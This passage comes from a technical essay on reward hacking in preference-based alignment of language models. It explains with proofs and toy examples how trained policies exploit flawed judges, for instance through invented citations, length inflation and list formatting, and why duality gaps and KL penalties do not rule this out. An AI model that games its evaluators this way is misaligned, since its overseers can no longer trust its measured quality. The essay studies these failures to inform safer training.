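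Different models do share such biases. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four Llama and Qwen models compare pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering and repeated the comparison. Each type of rewrite changed the verdict in 25% to 43% of cases for every model. Zhou found that Llama and Gemma judges also accepted wrong answers from a policy trained against a Qwen judge, and that a panel of all three unanimously accepted more than half of those answers.

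A larger evaluator isn't necessarily safe either. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward in their language-model experiment, but they did not train a policy on it for comparison because they found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimization.

### Does optimizing preferences directly avoid hacking?

Munos and colleagues write that optimizing preferences directly, instead of a learned reward, has "the potential to avoid reward hacking". They don't defend this remark separately, but they do argue that a reward model depends on which responses appear in its training data, while an ideal preference model does not. This could matter for hacking, because training changes which responses the policy gives.

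Their argument about reward models assumes unlimited data. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward then correctly predicts each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data, but it may still be wrong about individual pairs. In the earlier cycle, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each two thirds of the time. If half of the responses in the data are y₁ and the rest are split evenly, y₃ wins 54% of its comparisons, y₁ wins 50% and y₂ wins 46%, so y₃ gets the highest score. If y₂ is the common response instead, y₁ gets the highest score, even though people's preferences are the same.

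A preference model takes both responses as input, so it can learn the two-thirds majority for each pair from either dataset. Munos and colleagues prove that the learned reward depends on the dataset whenever Bradley–Terry cannot fit the preferences exactly. If it can fit them exactly, every dataset that covers all the responses gives the same reward in the limit, and the preference model has no such advantage.

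The argument also applies only to responses that the data-generating policy can produce, and it assumes a model that can represent any preference function. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data or an approximate model, a learned preference model may still depend on the data, because it will be more accurate where there are more comparisons. Hacking is most likely where comparisons are scarce, as with the flawed response that appears one time in 1,000, so we can learn little about hacking from the ideal case.

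With limited data, a preference model can do worse than a reward model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* considers K responses, each with a score that determines the true preferences, and n labels for every pair. The preference model estimates the preference for each pair from that pair's n labels alone, while the reward model estimates each response's score from the labels for all K − 1 pairs that include it. The upper bound on the largest error is greater for the preference model by a factor of order √K. With 100 responses, 100 labels per pair and 95% confidence, the bounds are about 25 percentage points for the preference model and 4 for the reward model.

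The example favors the reward model by assuming that a score exists. In the cycle, no score can reproduce all three majorities, so a reward model's worst error is at least 1/6 however many labels it has, while the preference model's error would shrink to zero with more labels. A neural preference model also pools information across pairs, so its disadvantage on limited data is probably smaller than in the example. Dropping the score removes an error that more data cannot fix, but it can increase the errors from limited data.

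Experiments with prompted judges also count against the claim. When Tripathi and colleagues had the same four models score each answer separately from 1 to 7, the rewrites changed the preferred answer in only 9% of cases, compared with 35% in direct comparisons. In another test, where both answers followed the formatting instructions equally well, the models gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. A judge that has to name a winner may choose by style when quality is equal. Separate scores could also miss small but real improvements, which would explain part of the difference. None of these judges was a preference model trained on human comparisons.

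*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that models often reversed their verdicts on repeated comparisons of answers whose separate scores barely differed. Random reversals are harder to hack than a consistent bias towards assertive wording, because they average out towards a 50% win rate and give a policy little to exploit.

Removing the separate reward model does not prevent hacking either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that similar failures occur with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without first building a reward model. DPO still assumes Bradley–Terry, so this is weaker evidence about general preference models. Gupta and colleagues tested a general preference model with Nash-EMA, an algorithm from Munos and colleagues. On one task, the trained policy reached a competitive win rate only by writing much longer and more idiosyncratic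 answers. Gupta and colleagues call the general problem *preference hacking*, in which a learned preference model is inaccurate on responses unlike those in its data, and the policy learns to give the responses that the model overrates.

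## Why a small duality gap does not limit hacking

A policy can hack its judge and still have a duality gap of zero. The gap is 2w − 1, where w is the best response's win rate against the policy. Measuring win rates with the judge's preference P̂ gives the *proxy gap*, and measuring them with the true preference P* gives the *true gap*. The proxy gap depends only on the policy and the judge, so a proxy gap of 0.02 stays 0.02 whether people agree with the judge or disagree with it about everything.

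### Proof that the true gap can be almost anything

Take a single prompt with finitely many responses, and any policy π whose proxy gap is zero. Let y₀ be the response that π gives least often, and suppose that people always prefer y₀ to every other response. An opponent that always gives y₀ wins whenever π gives something else, and it wins half the time when π also gives y₀. Its true win rate is therefore

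P*(y₀ ≻ π) = (1 − π(y₀)) + ½·π(y₀) = 1 − ½·π(y₀)

Doubling this and subtracting one gives a true gap of 1 − π(y₀).

With K responses, the least likely one has a probability of at most 1/K, so the true gap is at least 1 − 1/K. For a policy that chooses evenly among 1,000 responses, this lower bound is 0.999. If the policy always gives the same response, π(y₀) is zero and the true gap is 1, the largest possible value. Such policies are common solutions to preference games. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, drew samples of 64 responses from a language model and used a preference model to compare every pair in each sample. In 73.8% of the samples, one response beat all the others, so the Nash policy for that sample always gave that response.

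No other choice of P* makes the true gap larger, because every opponent ties with π when both give the same response. Weaker preferences for y₀ produce smaller gaps, and the true gap is zero if people are indifferent between all responses. When the proxy gap is zero, the true gap can therefore take any value from 0 to 1 − π(y₀). The same is true for a proxy gap of any size, because the calculation does not depend on the proxy gap.

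A judge can be this wrong about people's preferences and still pass a basic test, because it only has to be wrong about y₀. If P* equals P̂ in every comparison that doesn't include y₀, the true gap is still 1 − π(y₀). If the reference policy gives y₀ one time in a million, the judge is exactly right on at least 99.9998% of pairs sampled from it. A language model has an enormous number of responses this rare.

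A large true gap doesn't by itself mean that π is hacking the judge. It means that some opponent beats π under P*, while hacking means losing to the base policy π₀ under P* and beating it under P̂. A similar construction covers hacking directly. Let S be the set of responses that π gives less often than π₀ does. Suppose that the responses in S are correct and all others are wrong, that a correct response always beats a wrong one, and that other pairs tie. Then

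P*(π₀ ≻ π) = ½ + ½·(π₀(S) − π(S))

If the base policy π₀ gives a correct response 80% of the time and the trained policy does so 10% of the time, the base policy wins 85% of comparisons. So for any policy that differs from π₀ and beats it according to the judge, even one with a proxy gap of zero, there is a true preference under which that policy is hacking.

### A good answer, a mediocre answer and a hack

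Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is good, B is mediocre, and H is a hack, for example a fluent answer with invented citations. The judge is right about A and B but badly wrong about H:

| | Judge (P̂) | True preference (P*) |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 80% |
| A beats H | 10% | 95% |
| B beats H | 10% | 90% |

Consider a policy that gives H with probability h and otherwise gives A. Under the judge's preference, the policy's best opponent always gives H, which wins 90% of the time against A and half the time against H. This opponent's win rate is 0.9 − 0.4h, so the proxy gap is 0.8 − 0.8h. Under the true preference, the best opponent always gives A and has a win rate of 0.5 + 0.45h, so the true gap is 0.9h.

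| Probability of H | Proxy gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.225 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

Ranking these policies by proxy gap puts them in exactly the wrong order. A developer who kept the policy with the smallest proxy gap would keep the one that always gives the hack.

A large proxy gap does not indicate hacking either. "Always A" and "Always B" never give the hack, yet both have a proxy gap of 0.8, because the judge prefers H to either A or B 90% of the time. Their proxy gaps are equal even though "Always A" is the best policy under P* and "Always B" has a true gap of 0.6.

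The two gaps don't always move in opposite directions during training. Suppose the base policy gives A 50% of the time, B 49% and H 1%. The judge's average error on pairs of this policy's responses is only 0.016. The table shows the self-play update described earlier, with a learning rate of 1 and no KL penalty.

| Round | Share of H | Win rate against base, judge | Win rate against base, true | Proxy gap | True gap |
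|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 50% | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 7% | 61% | 56% | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 26% | 69% | 49% | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 97% | 89% | 10% | 0.03 | 0.87 |

In the first five rounds, A replaces B and the policy actually improves. H then takes over because the judge prefers it to both. The proxy gap shrinks in every round, so it does not indicate when training should have stopped.

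By round 9 the policy meets the definition of hacking, since it beats the base policy according to the judge but narrowly loses to it under P*. Its true gap is nevertheless smaller than the base policy's. The true gap measures losses to the strongest opponent, "always A", and the base policy, which gives B about half the time, also does poorly against that opponent. A developer who could measure the true gap would still need to compare the policy with its base directly to detect the hacking.

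### Would an adversarial opponent expose the hack?

A policy can have a small duality gap and still hack, even though the gap involves a search for the opponent that does the most damage to the policy. If the policy has learned to give a bad answer, we might expect a capable opponent to beat it with a good one.

The judge that scores the policy also scores the opponent. Against "always H", an opponent that gives A wins 95% of comparisons under P* but only 10% according to the judge, so it can do no better than copy H and win half. Against "always A", the best response is H. The opponent therefore finds the hack, and training against it moves the policy toward H. A stronger opponent finds the hack more reliably.

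The opponent may find a second hack that the judge prefers to H. The proxy gap of "always H" is then positive, but training closes it by switching to the second hack. The opponent pushes the policy away from hacking only if the judge prefers some good response to the hack, which can happen when the judge's preferences contain a cycle.

An opponent can still help people check the judge. When it beats "always A" with H, a person who reads both answers can see that the judge chose wrongly. But that information comes from the person, and the gap doesn't include it. The opponent's win rate would measure the true gap only if P* scored the comparisons.

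The policy's results against itself are even less informative, because every policy wins exactly half its comparisons with its own copy, whatever the judge. This is true of "always A", "always H", and even a policy that prints random characters. A steady 50% in self-play is therefore not evidence that training has reached a Nash policy or that the policy's answers are good.

### How the judge's error connects the two gaps

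The proxy gap can bound the true gap only if the difference between P̂ and P* is also bounded. Let D = sup|P̂ − P*| be the judge's largest error over all pairs of responses.

An opponent's win rate against π is an average over π's responses. If no single comparison is off by more than D, the average isn't either. So for each response y, P̂(y ≻ π) and P*(y ≻ π) differ by at most D. The highest win rate under P̂ and the highest under P* then also differ by at most D, even if different responses achieve them. Since the gap doubles the highest win rate and subtracts one,

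|true gap − proxy gap| ≤ 2·sup|P̂ − P*|

If the judge is never off by more than 5 percentage points, a policy with a proxy gap of 0 has a true gap of at most 0.1, twice the judge's maximum error. A policy can reach this limit. Suppose the judge calls every comparison a tie, but one response actually beats each of the others 55% of the time. A policy that never gives that response has a proxy gap of 0 and a true gap of 0.1.

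In the example with A, B and H, the judge's worst error is 0.85, in the comparison of A with H. The bound is twice that, 1.7, which rules out nothing because both gaps always lie between 0 and 1. The bound can be informative only when the worst error is below one half, and the judge's error on a hack like H is larger than that.

A judge's error can hide a large true gap behind a small proxy gap only if the judge underrates an opponent's response against π, as it underrates A against H. Overrating a response makes the proxy gap too large, as it does for "always A".

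Developers can't measure the worst error, since they can't check every pair of responses. They can estimate the average error on a sample, and Hosseini and colleagues prove a bound that starts from such an average. Their algorithm, Best-of-Nash, doesn't retrain the model. It draws N responses from the reference policy, asks the judge about every pair, and solves the resulting small game exactly. Given enough samples, the answer's true gap satisfies

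true gap ≤ 3·ε·C

Here ε is the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses from the reference policy. The coverage C is 1 divided by the probability of the reference policy's least likely response.

The proof splits an opponent's true win rate into the win rate according to the judge and the judge's error. The first part is at most one half for any opponent that uses only responses in the sample, because the algorithm has found the sample's Nash policy. The second part is the judge's average error on responses that the policy and the opponent give, which may be rare under the reference policy. This average can be as much as C times the known average error ε. The rest of the proof deals with opponents that use responses outside the sample.

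In the A, B and H example, ε is 0.116 and C is 100, so the bound is about 35. To guarantee a true gap of 0.1, the judge's error would have to be below 0.00033. For a language model, C is at least the number of possible responses, which was 10^500 in the earlier example. The number of samples the theorem requires also grows in proportion to C, while Hosseini and colleagues used 64 responses in their main experiments. Those experiments report win rates judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rather than gaps. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of general requests, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate against reference answers from 44.1% to 68.8%.

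No algorithm can remove the dependence on coverage. Hosseini and colleagues prove this with two worlds in which the judge gives the same verdicts. Suppose the reference policy gives each of 100 responses equally often. The judge estimates that y₁ beats each of the others two thirds of the time and that the others all tie with one another. In fact, y₁ beats y₂ every time in one world and loses to it two thirds of the time in the other. The judge is right about every other pair in both worlds, so its root-mean-square error is less than half a percentage point.

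An algorithm that uses only the judge must produce the same policy in both worlds. If that policy gives y₁ with probability p, its true gap is at least (1 − p)/3 in the first world and at least p/3 in the second. Whatever p is, one of these bounds is at least 1/6. The judge's Nash policy always gives y₁, so its true gap is 0 in the first world and 1/3 in the second.

Poor coverage does more damage in preference games than with scalar rewards. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the best possible bound for a reward model grows only with the square root of coverage and requires coverage only of the policy one wants to match. In a preference game, the reference policy also has to cover the responses that opponents might use.

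### Guarantees for the true preference

Some theorems bound the shortfall under P*, although the learner never sees P* directly. The invariance argument does not apply to them because they assume that the data came from P*.

In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) distinguish their problem, finding the Nash policy for P* from only a sample of labels, from that of Munos and colleagues, who study how to compute the Nash policy when the preference is fixed and known. Ye and colleagues warn that simply solving the game for an estimated P̂ typically leads to severe over-optimization.

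They assume that each label is a random draw from P*, so if people prefer y to y′ 70% of the time, the dataset marks y as the winner with probability 0.7. They also assume that P* is one of a known set of candidate preference functions, so the learner could identify it with enough data.

Their first theorem applies to a fixed dataset of n comparisons. The algorithm considers all candidates that fit the data about as well as the best one, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. With high probability, the policy's exploitability under P*, in the KL-penalized game, is at most

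4β·√(C′/n)

where β² is twice the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by the allowed probability of failure. The coefficient C′ describes how well the dataset covers the comparisons that matter. It is large if two candidates can agree on the data while disagreeing about how the Nash policy does against some opponent.

With a million candidates, 95% confidence and 100,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.07 if C′ is 1. If C′ is 100, the bound is 0.73, which is more than the largest possible exploitability in a game without a penalty.

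Ye and colleagues think the coefficient "probably explodes" for language models, because even similar models have very different distributions over long responses. They cite an RLHF run in which the trained policy's responses were, on average, more than e^25 (about 72 billion) times as likely under that policy as under the starting model. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters.

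The second theorem avoids this requirement by collecting new labels during training. In each round, the main policy is the Nash policy for the current estimate of P*. A second policy, the *enhancer*, looks for responses whose results against the main policy are most uncertain. People then compare the two policies' responses, and the learner updates its estimate. In the earlier example, as soon as the policy started to give H, people would compare H with other responses and mostly reject it. The estimate would improve, and the policy would no longer benefit from giving H.

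The theorem guarantees that the policy from at least one round has exploitability at most ε under P*, again in the penalized game. The number of rounds depends on how many times a learner that has fitted all the earlier comparisons can still mispredict new ones. If ten rounds were enough, the theorem would require about 1.4 million comparisons per round for a million candidates, 95% confidence and ε = 0.05.

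Ye and colleagues used a preference model based on LLaMA3-8B in place of P*. The same model labeled the training data and scored the main evaluation, in which the policy trained with new labels beat one trained on a fixed dataset 78% of the time. That evaluation tests whether the method can learn a preference from its labels, but not whether people share that preference. In a separate evaluation, GPT-4 judged each policy's answers against its own. The policy trained with new labels again did better, winning 17.7% of comparisons, against 9.4% for the other policy.

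*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gets a stronger result by assuming more about P*. The paper describes each response by a known list of d numbers, its features. A d × d matrix Θ, the only unknown, combines the features of two responses into a single number, and a known function such as the logistic curve turns that number into a win probability. Θ is antisymmetric, so the model can represent cycles.

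Their theorem applies to any estimate of Θ and the Nash policy of the penalized game based on that estimate. It bounds the policy's true penalized gap by a multiple of the estimate's squared error, measured on the policy's responses. With a logistic curve and a KL penalty of strength 0.1, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.03 on the gap. Halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter of that, 0.0075.

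The bound scales with the square of the error because of antisymmetry and the penalty together. Any antisymmetric estimate correctly gives a tie between the policy and its own copy, so an error can matter only to the extent that the best opponent differs from the policy. The gap is therefore at most about the error times the distance between the two. The penalty keeps that distance to at most about the square root of the gap, so the gap is at most about the error squared. Without the penalty, the bound shrinks only in proportion to the error.

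The theorem also holds for bad estimates, but its bound is then useless. To make the error small, Lee and colleagues assume that labels come from P* and that the learner can generate responses covering every direction in the feature space. The sum of the gaps over T rounds then grows only as fast as (log T)², but this is multiplied by a factor of at least d⁵, where d is the number of features. With 100 features, that factor is at least 10 billion.

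A hack can also go undetected because of the assumption about features. If an accurate citation and an invented one have the same features, the model has to predict the same win rates for both, however many labels it receives. P* then lies outside the model and the theorem doesn't apply.

Even when all their assumptions hold, the theorems apply only to the preference that generated the labels. In the earlier medical example, labels from the crowd would train the algorithms to give the confident wrong answer. The theorems would correctly guarantee a small gap under the crowd's preference, but they would not bound the gap under a preference for medically correct answers.

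### Calling the gap a measure of alignment

Some papers describe the duality gap in terms that suggest more than a result about the judge. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), calls a small gap "a formal certificate of approximate alignment". This follows from the survey's definition of an aligned policy as one that no other policy beats under the preference used in the game. The survey, which takes its formula for the gap from Zhang and colleagues, adds that this preference usually comes from a preference model. A small gap then certifies only that the policy is close to unbeatable according to that model. The survey's introduction separately lists the mismatch between proxy rewards and intended goals as a problem for existing methods.

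*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists "duality gaps that measure alignment quality" among its contributions. Its method trains a policy against several opponents at once, such as earlier versions of itself. Its duality gap is the most one player could gain by switching policies while the others keep theirs. With two players, this is half the penalized duality gap.

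The phrase is reasonable within their theory, where all the players share one preference oracle and that oracle is the alignment target. If the oracle is P*, a small gap means that the policy is close to optimal by people's own preferences, apart from the effect of the penalty.

In the main experiments, however, a reward model called ArmoRM replaces the oracle. It scores each response, so without a penalty the Nash policy would always give the highest-scoring response. A gap of zero would then mean that training had fully maximized ArmoRM's score, which is where one would expect any flaws in ArmoRM to do the most damage. Wu and colleagues write that optimizing imperfect reward proxies "remains vulnerable to reward hacking", although they say this about methods based on reward models, not their own.

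They don't report the gap for any language model. Their evidence of better alignment comes from benchmarks and from judges that weren't used in training. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended requests, their method scored 57.2% with GPT-5-mini as the judge, compared with 56.2% for INPO. The scores were 49.2% and 47.8% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and 54.1% and 49.3% with an older version of GPT-4.

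## When cycles and a reference policy hold a hack back

In the example with a good answer A, a mediocre answer B and a hack H, the Nash policy always gave H because the judge preferred H to both other answers. Cycles in the judge's preferences and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy are both common in preference games, and either can make the Nash policy for a flawed judge give the hack less often.

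### A judge that prefers something to the hack

Suppose the judge now prefers B to H 60% of the time, and nothing else in the example changes. Its preferences form a cycle. The margin is the win rate doubled, minus one, so that a tie has a margin of zero:

| | Judge's win rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 0.6 |
| B over H | 60% | 0.2 |
| H over A | 90% | 0.8 |

Let a, b and h be the probabilities of responses A, B and H. At the Nash policy, no response has an advantage. H's average margin against the policy is 0.8a − 0.2b, which is zero when b is four times a. A's average margin is 0.6b − 0.8h, which is zero when h is three times a. The Nash policy therefore has a proxy gap of zero while giving A 12.5% of the time, B 50% and the hack, H, 37.5%.

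Under the judge's preference, this policy ties with every opponent, including the base policy it was trained from. If the base policy gave A 50% of the time, B 49% and H 1%, as before, the trained policy would win only 29% of comparisons against it under the true preference. The trained policy is worse, but this does not strictly meet the working definition of hacking, which requires a gain according to the judge.

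In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the *other* two. This has some odd consequences. The table changes one of the judge's preferences at a time:

| Change to the judge | A | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| B beats H 90% of the time, not 60% | 36.4% | 36.4% | 27.3% |
| A beats B 52% of the time, not 80% | 19.2% | 76.9% | 3.8% |
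| H beats A 60% of the time, not 90% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| B beats H 49% of the time, not 60% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The proxy gap is zero in every row. In the fourth row, the judge's worst mistake is much smaller, yet the hack's share rises from 37.5% to 60%. H has to appear often enough to cancel what A gains by beating B, and that takes more of H when H beats A by less. In the last row, B wins slightly less than half the time against H, so the cycle disappears and the policy always gives the hack.

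A Bradley–Terry reward instead ranks responses by their average win rate in the data, and a policy that maximizes it always gives the top-ranked response. If the three responses are equally common in the data, H wins 60% on average, A 47% and B 43%, so the policy always gives H. If 90% of the data is B and the rest is split evenly between A and H, A wins 75%, B 49% and H 43%, so the policy always gives A, the best answer. The Nash policy avoids always giving H, but it also gives up always giving A.

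No reward would reproduce the Nash policy's mixture. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with three options, a reward maximizer that starts from a uniform reference policy must end up choosing a single option, splitting evenly between two, or splitting evenly among all three.

A cycle limits a hack only if the judge prefers some other response to it, and that response may not be good. Suppose the judge prefers invented citations to flattery, flattery to padding, and padding to invented citations, and prefers all three to any honest answer. The Nash policy then mixes the three hacks and never answers honestly.

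Munos et al. and Liu et al. both present mixing as an advantage because a model that mixes keeps responses that a minority prefers. This makes sense when the cycle comes from real disagreement between people. In the example above, the true preference has no cycle, since people prefer A to B and both to H. The cycle comes entirely from the judge's errors, so mixing keeps H, which hardly anyone wants.

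### How often would a cycle include the hack?

Cycles seem to be less common with better judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found cycles in 2.0% of triplets in a set of GPT-4o labels, and fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. However, when the judges reasoned in writing before comparing two answers, they were more accurate but produced more cycles.

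With a weak judge, cycles may come from the same biases that make hacking easy. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were about equally inconsistent whether the compared models were close in quality or far apart. The paper's explanation is that this judge could not distinguish better answers from worse ones, so its biases mostly decided the result.

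These counts come from ordinary answers, but hacking depends on whether any response beats the hack. Liu and colleagues prove that if each labeler ranks n responses at random, with no response vastly more popular than the rest, the probability that one response beats all the others approaches zero as n grows. With three labelers it shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The theorem doesn't cover hacks, because a hack is a response that the judge favors strongly and consistently. Most of the samples that Hosseini and colleagues drew had a single winner, which also suggests that cycles can't be relied on to hold a hack back.

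### What the KL penalty does to the equilibrium

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy μ works even when the judge prefers the hack to everything else. In the penalized game, a player facing a fixed opponent π′ chooses π to maximize

Σ π(y)·P̂(y ≻ π′) − τ·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/μ(y))

The opponent's own penalty is left out because the player cannot affect it. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must not change the total. This requires P̂(y ≻ π′) − τ·log(π(y)/μ(y)) to be the same for every response y. Solving for π(y), and setting π′ equal to π because both players use the same policy at equilibrium, gives

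π(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P̂(y ≻ π)/τ)

Since π appears on both sides, this is an equation to solve and not a formula to apply once.

The two-response case is easy to solve. Suppose μ gives H one-thousandth as often as A, and the judge prefers H to A 90% of the time. Whatever mixture the policy uses, H's win rate against it is 0.4 higher than A's, so the equilibrium odds of H against A are e^(0.4/τ)/1,000. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that people prefer A to H 95% of the time.

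| τ | Share of H | Penalized gap | Ordinary proxy gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 0 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 74.9% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.04 | 95.7% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.86 |

Halving the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 turns the hack from an occasional answer into the usual one. The penalized gap is zero in both cases, because each policy is the exact equilibrium of its own game. Wu and colleagues call a policy "ε-approximate Nash" if its gap is at most ε, and all four policies qualify with ε = 0. The ordinary proxy gap does change with τ, but it is smallest for the policy that hacks most.

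The penalty does limit how often the equilibrium policy gives hacks, however wrong the judge is. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the odds of a hack at equilibrium are at most e^(1/τ) times the odds under the reference policy μ. With τ = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If hacks make up one in a million of the reference policy's responses, the equilibrium policy gives them at most 2.2% of the time. With τ = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and the limit is useless. A small penalized gap can help show that a policy is near this equilibrium, but the limit depends only on μ and τ.

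COMAL and Magnetic Preference Optimization lose this protection because they reset the reference policy after each stage. In the two-response example with τ = 0.1, the first stage ends with H at 5.2%. The second stage uses that policy as its reference and ends at 74.9%, and the third ends at 99.4%. Every stage uses the stronger penalty, but from the second stage on, the penalty pulls towards a policy that already hacks.

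In the three-way cycle, weakening the penalty moves the hack's share towards 37.5% instead of 100%, so the two features can work together.

### Regularized self-play in a toy game and in language models

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, tested what a penalty does when the preference used in training is wrong. Their toy game has two players who each choose a number. The first player chooses y to make this payoff large, and the second chooses y′ to make it small:

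(α/2)·y′² + (y′ − 1)(y − 1) − (α/2)·y²

Training uses α = 1, but the true game has α = 2. The equilibrium is y = 0 and y′ = 1 in the training game, and y = −0.2 and y′ = 0.6 in the true one. Over 20 rounds with early stopping, self-play with a well-tuned penalty came closer to the true equilibrium, while self-play without a penalty moved toward the training game's equilibrium.

The result depends on where the reference point is. Tang and colleagues assume that it lies near the true equilibrium, on the far side from the training equilibrium, so pulling the policy towards the reference also pulls it towards the true equilibrium. Suppose the penalty is half the squared distance to the reference point. With the reference at (−0.4, 0.2), the penalized equilibrium is (−0.32, 0.76), which is 0.20 away from the true one, compared with 0.45 without a penalty. With the reference at (0.4, 1.8), on the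 other side of the training equilibrium, the penalized equilibrium is 0.82 away, which is worse than having no penalty. The toy game shows that a penalty can help if the reference policy is good in the respects where the judge is bad, which developers have to establish some other way.

In their main experiments, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct against PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where another language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rates below include the benchmark's correction for length.

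Tang and colleagues ran SPPO, an existing self-play method with no reference penalty, for nine iterations. The win rate rose from 26.4% to 29.2% by the third iteration, then fell to 22.9% by the eighth. The average answer grew from 1,802 to 3,402 characters by the ninth. They attribute the decline to over-optimization of PairRM, which is consistent with the growing length. The win rate declined less in a similar run with a KL penalty.

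They also compared different penalties. The usual one, KL(π‖μ), is the *reverse* KL divergence. The *forward* divergence, KL(μ‖π), mainly penalizes a policy for dropping responses that μ often gives. The *chi-squared* divergence depends on the average of π(y)/μ(y), so it grows very quickly when a policy favors rare responses. For a policy that gives a one-in-a-thousand hack half the time, the reverse divergence is 2.8, the forward divergence 0.7 and the chi-squared divergence about 125. These are the results for Mistral after three iterations:

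| Penalty | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| none (SPPO) | 28.5% |
| chi-squared | 30.0% |
| reverse KL | 34.2% |
| forward and reverse KL | 35.4% |

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reverse KL penalty raised the win rate from 38.8% to 43.7%, but forward KL alone lowered it to just under 37%. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, reverse KL raised the win rate only from 50.5% to 51.8%. The choice of penalty matters, but Tang and colleagues chose the combined penalty for Mistral partly based on its two components' results on the same benchmark, which probably makes it look better than it is.

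It is less clear that the gains came from less hacking. PairRM preferred the penalized Mistral model's answers to those of SPPO's third iteration 57% of the time. If the penalty had worked mainly by stopping the model from exploiting PairRM, we would expect PairRM to prefer the unpenalized model. The penalty may have made training more effective in general, for example by reducing the circling described earlier. The penalized Llama model also wrote longer answers than the unpenalized one. The later iterations of SPPO are better evidence of hacking, but Tang and colleagues don't report how often PairRM preferred those iterations' answers, so we can't tell whether that rate kept rising as the benchmark score fell.

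The 57% win rate means that SPPO's third iteration had a proxy gap of at least 0.14, so it was not close to a Nash policy for PairRM. It was also not the better model on the benchmark.

### Distance from the reference is a poor guide to the judge's errors

The KL penalty depends on how rare a response is under μ, not on whether the judge is right about it. Gupta and colleagues object that KL divergence measures distance "independently of the uncertainty" in the judge's predictions. They argue that developers therefore get either hacking, if the penalty is too weak, or too little improvement, if it is too strong.

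We can see the second problem by adding an excellent answer G, as rare as H under μ, to the two-response example. The judge prefers G to A 90% of the time, correctly in this case, and rates G and H as equal. The equilibrium policy gives G and H 4.9% of the time each at τ = 0.1, and 43% each at τ = 0.05. The two are equally likely at every value of τ, so changing τ cannot make the policy adopt the improvement without also adopting the hack.

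The penalty does less to hold back a hack that μ already produces fairly often. Suppose the reference policy formats 20% of its answers as lists for no good reason, and the judge prefers a list 90% of the time. A penalty of τ = 0.1, which held the one-in-a-thousand hack to 5%, lets lists reach 93% of answers. This is because always writing lists has a KL divergence from μ of only 1.6, compared with 6.9 for always giving the rare hack.

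Gupta and colleagues observed something like this on a summarization task, where they compared REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method trained on a reward model, with two methods of their own that allow for the judge's uncertainty. REINFORCE inflated the length of its summaries and the other two methods did not, yet REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. A developer who used KL divergence as a warning sign would have suspected the models that had not inflated their summaries.

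Training on a general preference model did not prevent this either. The long Nash-EMA answers mentioned earlier came from a task that called for helpful replies in a conversation. Nash-EMA's and REINFORCE's answers were both about 40% to 50% longer than those of the two uncertainty-aware methods. REINFORCE formatted nearly every answer as a list, and Nash-EMA more than half. The evaluator, Gemini 1.5 Flash, still preferred Nash-EMA's answers to those of every other method. It no longer did so when Gupta and colleagues told it to judge answers on conciseness as well as helpfulness.

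A penalty still helps a lot when the judge is an ordinary learned model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a policy trained on a standard reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With a reward model trained to give cautious scores, the penalty hurt because it ruled out good policies that were far from the reference.

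## Poker programs: equilibrium in a simplified game, losses in the real one

Researchers have calculated counterparts of the proxy gap and the true gap for poker programs, though they have not been able to calculate either gap for a language model. Full poker was too large to solve, so programmers solved a simplified version and used that solution to play the real game. The simplified game corresponds to the judge's preference P̂, and real poker to P*.

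### Simplifying a game that is too large to solve

Most of this work used two-player limit Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, up to five public cards appear over four rounds of betting, and bet sizes are fixed. A player can face about 3.2 × 10^14 distinguishable situations.

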